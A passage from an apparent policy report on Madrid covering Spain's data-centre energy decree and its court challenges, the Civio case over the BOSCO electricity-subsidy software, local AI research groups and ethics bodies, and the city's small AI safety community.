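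Developers with pending applications have three months to show that they comply. Those with a permit but no connection have six months, until about 22 May 2027, and may lose the permit if they fail to do so, as Economía Digital's *El decreto de centros de datos amenaza con tumbar permisos eléctricos* (2026) reported. Centres that host the sensitive public systems have twelve months to adapt.

### Why hourly matching is difficult

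A data centre that draws a constant 20 MW uses 175,200 megawatt hours (MWh) a year, and 80% of that is 140,160 MWh. If the rule applied only to the annual total, the owner could comply by signing a contract with a solar farm of about 70 MW, since a megawatt of solar panels in central Spain produces roughly 2,000 MWh a year. The farm would supply the required amount, an average of 384 MWh a day.

Matching every hour means having 16 MW of renewable power at three in the morning as well as at noon. If the farm produces enough for ten hours a day, it covers 160 MWh of the daily requirement directly, and the owner needs another 224 MWh for the fourteen dark hours. The farm generates that much extra by day, but the owner would need a very large battery to store it until night, and somewhat more panels to make up for the losses. Wind contracts would reduce the battery capacity needed, except on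 still nights. Winter is harder because the days are shorter and the panels produce less.

An owner who falls short can pay compensation of up to €16 per MWh for poor hourly matching and up to €25 per MWh for a lack of new renewables. In this example, the solar farm without a battery would leave 81,760 MWh unmatched over the year. At €16 for each unmatched MWh, that would cost about €1.3 million, or €7.50 for each MWh the centre uses. A centre with no new renewable supply would pay both charges on 140,160 MWh, about €5.7 million a year. Qué!'s *Multas a centros de datos de hasta 60 millones* (2026) added the two rates for a maximum of €41 per MWh and reported that fines could reach €60 million.

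The October draft offered data centres an easier option, described in El Español's *El Gobierno mantiene el pulso a los centros de datos* (2026). They could take five years to reach 80% in each hour if they agreed to be the first to disconnect when the grid failed. The final decree keeps a similar transitional scheme for centres running by the end of 2030, with a first phase until the end of 2028 and stricter requirements from 2029. Most centres have batteries and generators for short power cuts, but their customers pay for uninterrupted service, and the owners would bear the risk that the backup fails.

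### Electricity bills against investment

The government's main argument is that data centres could raise other consumers' electricity bills. A data centre consumes electricity at a nearly constant rate and usually adds to demand without replacing any fossil fuel. Without new renewable plants to supply it, gas plants run for more hours, and in Spain's wholesale market the last plant needed to meet demand generally sets the price for everyone. Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reported the official estimate that the decree would prevent a €5 billion rise in electricity bills.

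The other argument is about speculation. Sara Aagesen, the minister for ecological transition, said data centre projects already had permits for 15 GW and another 20 GW were in the queue, according to Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). The national AI strategy expected data centres to need between 3.5 and 4 GW in 2030, so the permits cover about four times that amount. Some holders presumably want to sell a site with a permit attached, and in the meantime they block capacity that a factory or another data centre could use.

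These two arguments partly conflict. A speculative project that is never built takes up a place on the grid but uses no electricity, so it cannot raise bills by making power plants burn more gas. A larger speculative share of the 15 GW therefore strengthens the case for clearing the queue but weakens the case for an hourly renewable rule.

Spain DC, the data centre industry association, calls the decree a "veto de facto" on new centres. Its executive director is Begoña Villacís, a former deputy mayor of Madrid. El Español's *El sector de los centros de datos rechaza el remozado 'decretazo'* (2026) reported that when the October draft offered a choice between strict matching and early disconnection, the industry said the government was letting it choose the rope to hang itself with. "Veto" seems too strong if an owner can pay €7.50 per MWh and keep the permit. The term is more convincing for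 projects whose lenders will not accept the risk of a €60 million fine or a lost connection.

Estimates of the lost investment vary widely. El Español's *El Gobierno arriesga 66.900M de inversión extranjera* (2026) reported that €66.9 billion of foreign investment was at risk across Spain. Four days later, the newspaper referred to a €9 billion outflow that the industry wanted to stop. The larger sum is a poor measure of the decree's cost, because companies often announce projects they never build, with or without new rules.

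Diego Rodríguez Rodríguez, an economist at Madrid's Universidad Complutense and the research foundation Fedea, published an independent critique, *Una nota sobre las implicaciones del Proyecto de Real Decreto* (2026). He agreed that data centres should use resources efficiently but considered the energy requirements in the August draft disproportionate. He also considered them discriminatory, because a factory with the same pattern of consumption would face no such conditions. Renewable energy associations and electricity distributors had also objected, although the renewable energy group would gain customers from the rule. The government has since raised the threshold and added the transition, which partly answers the complaint that the requirements were disproportionate, but the rule still singles out one industry.

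The regional government objected to the 2025 draft as over-regulation and announced in November 2026 that it would go to court. Madrid has a direct interest in the outcome because it has more installed capacity than any other region in Spain.

Environmental groups have asked for more. Fundación Renovables, a Madrid foundation that promotes renewable energy, raised water shortages, the use of waste heat and benefits for host municipalities in *Consulta Pública previa al proyecto de Real Decreto de eficiencia energética* (2025). The new water limit partly addresses the concern about water. The 20 MW centre in the example could use about 14 million litres a year, less than six Olympic swimming pools. But the limit applies to each megawatt hour, so it does not cap the total that ten such centres could take from one town's supply. It also does not limit how much land they may occupy, which is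 a matter for municipal and regional planning.

### The challenge in the Supreme Court

The Council of State, the government's highest advisory body, had warned of legal problems before the cabinet approved the decree. It disagreed with the draft on more than ten points, according to El Español's *El decreto de los 'data centers' chocó en más de una decena* (2026). Among other things, it said that the government was intruding on the regions' powers and that any rules applied retroactively to existing permits had to be proportionate.

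Spain DC made the second point central to its appeal to the Supreme Court, arguing that the decree imposes new conditions on projects that already have permits and, in some cases, are well into construction. El Español's *SpainDC lleva al Supremo el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reported that Spain DC also objects to the urgent procedure and to the government's failure to notify the European Commission. The argument about permits looks stronger for companies that have already spent heavily than for those that hold a permit but have built nothing.

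By 2 December the court had agreed to hear three appeals, from Spain DC, the government of Aragón and Merlin Properties, a Madrid property company that builds data centres. Economía Digital's *El Supremo admite los recursos contra el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) did not list the Comunidad de Madrid among the appellants. The judges were still considering whether to suspend the decree during the case. Their agreement to hear the appeals does not indicate how they will rule.

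The next government could make the case irrelevant by amending or repealing the royal decree, which it can do without a vote in parliament, although the March decree-law would still require it to set some conditions for data centres. The fines and compensation come from a separate decree-law, which lapses unless the lower house or its standing committee ratifies it within 30 days. If neither the court nor the next government acts, developers with unused permits will have to show by late May 2027 that they can meet the new requirements.

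## Universities, ethics organisations and the AI safety community

Researchers and campaigners in Madrid can test the AI systems that the region's governments and companies introduce, advise the people who write the rules or go to court, but they cannot decide which systems are introduced. The universities have by far the most staff, but Civio, a small Madrid non-profit, has had the clearest success, in a case about software that decides who gets help with electricity bills.

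### University and CSIC research

The main AI groups in Madrid have quite different specialities:

| Institution | Group | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Universidad Politécnica | Ontology Engineering Group | Organising knowledge so that computers can search and combine it |
| Universidad Complutense | GAIA | Solving problems by adapting earlier solutions; explaining AI decisions |
| Universidad Autónoma | BiDA Lab | Biometrics, such as face and signature recognition |
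| Universidad Carlos III | Planning and Learning Group | Automated planning of sequences of actions |
| Universidad Pontificia Comillas | Instituto de Investigación Tecnológica | AI for energy systems and industry |
| CSIC, the national research council | Institute of Mathematical Sciences, shared with three of the universities | Mathematics of machine learning, including resistance to manipulation |

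The CSIC has its headquarters in Madrid, but its specialist AI institute is near Barcelona.

Some of the most useful recent work tests language models built by other organisations. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on such questions, and its team included researchers from the Politécnica and Carlos III. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and the team measured how much probability each model gave to the option it chose. Reasoning made the models more confident, even when the answer was wrong. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat high confidence as a sign that an answer needs no review. The regional government's review protocols for inconclusive answers may not catch wrong answers given with high confidence.

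Another team, with members from the Autónoma, the Politécnica and Carlos III, tested how well models handle different varieties of Spanish. In *It's the same but not the same*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo, Melero and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a multiple-choice test on the grammar and vocabulary of seven varieties. All nine recognised the Spanish of Spain best, and only OpenAI's GPT-4o handled the differences between varieties well. Newer models may do better, but a developer in Madrid could easily miss this weakness because the models work best in the developer's own variety, even though about a million of the region's residents were born in Latin America.

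The Instituto de Ingeniería del Conocimiento, a research institute on the Autónoma's campus, built *RigoChat 2* (2025) by taking a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and training it further on pairs of better and worse answers in Spanish. The adaptation needed little computing power, and the new model beat the original on Spanish tasks. This is a realistic approach for a region without a large public AI computing centre, although the institute still depends on a foreign company for the underlying model.

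Universities influence policy mostly through the people they train and the tools they develop with public bodies. Researchers at Carlos III University and Cardiff University helped develop one such tool, VeriPol, which used the wording of a robbery report to estimate whether it was false. Spain's national police adopted VeriPol in 2018 and stopped using it in October 2024 because it had no legal validity, according to Civio. Civio also considered the tool unreliable.

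The Politécnica is also due to receive a quantum computer. The Comunidad de Madrid announced in May 2026 that it would buy the machine for universities, research centres and companies to share, but gave no price, supplier or delivery date. Quantum computers may help with some problems, such as simulating molecules, but current ones cannot train a large language model. The purchase will therefore probably do little for the university's AI research in the next few years.

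### OdiseIA and the Elcano Royal Institute

OdiseIA, an observatory of the social and ethical impact of AI, began with an event at Google's start-up campus in Madrid on 17 September 2019. It is a non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals, according to Fundación Pablo VI's *Nace OdiseIA, el primer observatorio del impacto social y ético*. The foundation, a Catholic organisation in Madrid, has a seat on OdiseIA's board. OdiseIA also ran a crowdfunding campaign, which Punt TIC, a Catalan network of digital centres, publicised as a way to make OdiseIA an independent association.

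OdiseIA's main outputs are guidance, training and joint projects. In November 2020 it launched GuIA, an initiative to turn ethical principles into practical advice (Panorama Audiovisual, *Arranca en España GuIA, la iniciativa que aterriza en la práctica*, 2020). Google, IBM, Microsoft and Telefónica took part. OdiseIA later agreed to work with CEU San Pablo University on research and training, and in 2023 with the Basque research centre Tecnalia on responsible AI in companies.

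OdiseIA has closer ties to the national government than any other ethics group described here. Its president, Idoia Salazar, worked with the government on the AI sandbox, a national seal for AI and the design of AESIA, the AI supervisor in A Coruña, according to her speaker biography, Tech Show Madrid's *Idoia Salazar*. The biography does not specify which parts of her advice the government adopted. OdiseIA's corporate members give it access to the people who build and buy AI, and companies are more likely to follow guidance they helped to write. But OdiseIA may find it harder to criticise its members in public.

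The Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank on international affairs, treats AI mainly as economic and strategic competition. Its analysts write policy papers on US-China rivalry, European regulation, disinformation and dependence on foreign technology. Government ministries and large companies, including Telefónica and Santander, sit on its board of trustees, so it is a good way to reach officials who negotiate in Brussels. Its papers would be little help to someone with a complaint about a particular algorithm.

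### BOSCO and the electricity subsidy

The national ministry for ecological transition created BOSCO to check applications for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. A 2017 decree bases eligibility on income and family circumstances. According to Boix Palop's legal article *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), households apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO. The software returns a yes or no without reasons, and the company must follow the result.

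BOSCO follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so it is much simpler than a language model, but Civio found that it was refusing the discount to some widows and large families who were entitled to it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reported in *Spain: Legal fight over an algorithm's code* that about half a million people who might have been eligible had been refused.

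Civio already knew the rules well. In 2018 it and the national markets regulator, the CNMC, had built an online tool that let people check whether they qualified and filled in much of the form for them. More than 300,000 people had used it by mid-2019, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019).

Also in 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specifications, test results, source code and any other document explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the national body that handles disputes over public information. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release the specifications and test results but let it withhold the code as intellectual property.

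Civio used the design documents to demonstrate errors and reported them to the government, as it recounts in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). But the documents describe only what the program should do. Checking what it actually does requires the source code, so Civio took the case to court. It lost in December 2021 and again on appeal in April 2024.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

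The government relied on two technical assessments, which Civio (2025) described after the final judgment. A ministry official argued that publishing the code could let someone mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or reach applicants' personal data. An expert from the National Cryptologic Centre, the government's computer security body, argued that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. Both lower courts accepted this.

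In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned their decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The court accepted that publication can carry risks but required the administration to show a specific danger and weigh it against the public interest. It reasoned that an argument that applies to all source code would give the government an automatic veto over every request. The judges noted that programmers can anticipate most security risks when they design a system, and that outside scrutiny can help to find faults. They cited Radar Covid, the Spanish contact-tracing app, as an example. Applicants' data were not at issue, because Civio had asked for the program, not the records it processes.

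The court also gave little weight to intellectual property, because the state owned BOSCO, did not sell it and had not explained how disclosure would harm it. In favour of disclosure, the court noted that BOSCO decided applications automatically, gave no reasons and could repeat one error across thousands of cases, and that no independent authority checked such programs.

Legal scholars disagree about how much BOSCO decides. The government called it a support tool, and the jurist Alejandro Huergo has compared it to a calculator that works out what the law already requires. Huergo argues that requesting the code in order to correct a mistake in a rule-bound decision is like requesting access to an official's mind. Boix Palop replies that the code determines the outcome in practice, because nobody reviews its results.

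Huergo is right that a mistake in the program does not change anyone's legal entitlement, but an applicant who receives an unexplained "no" may not know there is a mistake to challenge. It is also unclear how to challenge one. The government told the courts that applicants could contest a later administrative decision. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a commentary from August 2026, instead treats the last step as a private act by the electricity company, so the applicant would have to use consumer law.

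### What the government has disclosed since

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. There is no public report that the ministry has handed over the code since then. The case files in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include a functional analysis of BOSCO, its use cases and court papers, but no source code.

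The Galician government also refused to share the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers, according to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026). The government argued that disclosure would cost it the return on its investment, and cited unspecified security problems. Civio has appealed to the Galician high court.

Civio has €25,000 from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports legal cases on digital rights, to investigate how administrations respond to the ruling. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio will record the reasons administrations give for refusing and pick two or three cases for possible litigation. Its priorities include algorithms in social security and public employment services.

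The judgment may be harder to use against some of the AI in Madrid's regional administration. The state owned BOSCO, whereas the region buys much of its technology from companies, which have a stronger claim to protect their products. Source code also reveals less about a system that learns from data. Even with the code for CRON-IA, the planned system for patients with chronic diseases, researchers would need to know what data it learned from and how often it is wrong to check it.

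The AI Act would not fully close these gaps. Boix Palop points out that its narrow definition of AI excludes some systems, and these could include a program like BOSCO, which only carries out rules written by people. Civio and other members of a coalition on AI and citizens' rights want a compulsory national register of algorithms and automated systems. The inventory in the lapsed national AI bill would have covered only the national administration, and LADIA's register and advisory ethics committee would cover only the regional administration.

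### What AI safety adds to AI ethics

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It covers misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and loss of control, where a capable system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and people cannot easily stop it. Many people in the field think some of these harms could be irreversible, so they want tests and limits before the most capable systems are widely used.

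Ethics and rights organisations usually start with people already affected, such as a widow whom BOSCO refused or a patient whose skin colour makes a diagnostic tool less accurate. Some of these organisations worry that talk of future catastrophes takes attention and money from such cases. People in AI safety reply that waiting for clear evidence of a catastrophe would mean acting too late.

The two groups need some of the same things, including independent audits, reports of serious incidents and access for outside researchers. The experiment on overconfident models is useful to both. But a right to see BOSCO's code does little to control a general-purpose model that can operate a computer by itself, and a test for dangerous biological knowledge would not have helped people applying for an electricity discount.

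### EA Madrid and the first IAS meeting

AI safety in Madrid has mostly grown out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. An EA group in the city met every week around 2019 and held several larger events, but it did not last beyond 2020 as a formally coordinated group, partly because of the pandemic. The present EA Madrid advertises a relaxed monthly meeting for anyone interested. These meetings can introduce people to AI safety, but they also cover other subjects, such as animal welfare and climate change.

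EA Madrid also supported the first in-person meeting of IAS, the Spanish-speaking AI safety community, on 28 April 2026. Osmani Redondo organised the two-hour evening event at the offices of the software company Celonis, in the Tetuán district. IAS had already held monthly online meetings for several months, sponsored by BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. The event page listed BlueDot Impact as co-organiser.

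Redondo introduced the community, and the programme then had two talks and an open discussion. David Bravo Comas, director of AI Safety Barcelona, was to speak on the risks of creating something smarter than people, and Guillem Bas, who leads AI policy at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, on early warning signs. Before the meeting, the event page listed nine people as going, but the organisers have not published an attendance figure. There is no public record of a second meeting in Madrid or of a project that came out of the first.

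This count should exclude other AI meetups. AI Socratic Madrid, for example, holds a monthly discussion for people who work with AI. Its listed topics include alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), new tools, philosophy and geopolitics. Its members may care about safety, but the group's purpose is general debate.

### The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales

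The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales does the most developed policy work of the organisations at the IAS meeting. It studies threats that could cause global damage and proposes ways for Spanish-speaking countries to prepare for them. Besides AI, it has worked on pandemics and on food supplies after a disaster that blocks sunlight, such as a very large volcanic eruption.

Its work on AI focuses on European regulation and managing catastrophic risks. In 2023 it published proposals for Spain's AI sandbox, while the government was still preparing the decree and could change it more easily. It is unclear from the proposals whether the ministry used them or discussed them with the organisation.

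The Observatorio's team works remotely across Spain and Latin America, so it is better described as a Spanish-speaking organisation interested in Madrid's decisions than as a Madrid group. Bas shared the organisation's expertise at an evening talk in the city, but this did not create a local policy team.

### Comparison with Barcelona

Barcelona has a more established community than Madrid. AI Safety Barcelona has its own director, and 22 people attended its general meeting in spring 2025, according to the group's *AI Safety Bcn Spring 2025 GM* (2025). At the meeting, the group announced a technical reading group, an introductory reading group and a hackathon with prizes. It met at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, which made it visible to engineering students. Twenty-two is still a small number, and attendance at one meeting is a weak measure of what a group achieves.

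Barcelona's advantage probably comes partly from paid organising. Its EA group obtained a grant for a community organiser in 2023 and had about 20 active members by the end of that year, up from five to seven committed ones. The organiser said that people from abroad often leave before long and that meetings in English can exclude local people, problems that Madrid may share. IAS avoids the second problem by working in Spanish, and its online meetings let people stay involved after they move.

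Madrid has no publicly recorded AI safety organisation with paid local staff, and neither EA Madrid nor IAS has published a research programme or has any recorded contact with the digital ministry. Some people in the city may work remotely for organisations elsewhere, but that does not give Madrid an institution that could reply to a government consultation or supervise a student's research. The universities could fill part of this gap at little cost, since some of their researchers already study when language models give wrong answers and how much confidence the models assign to them.
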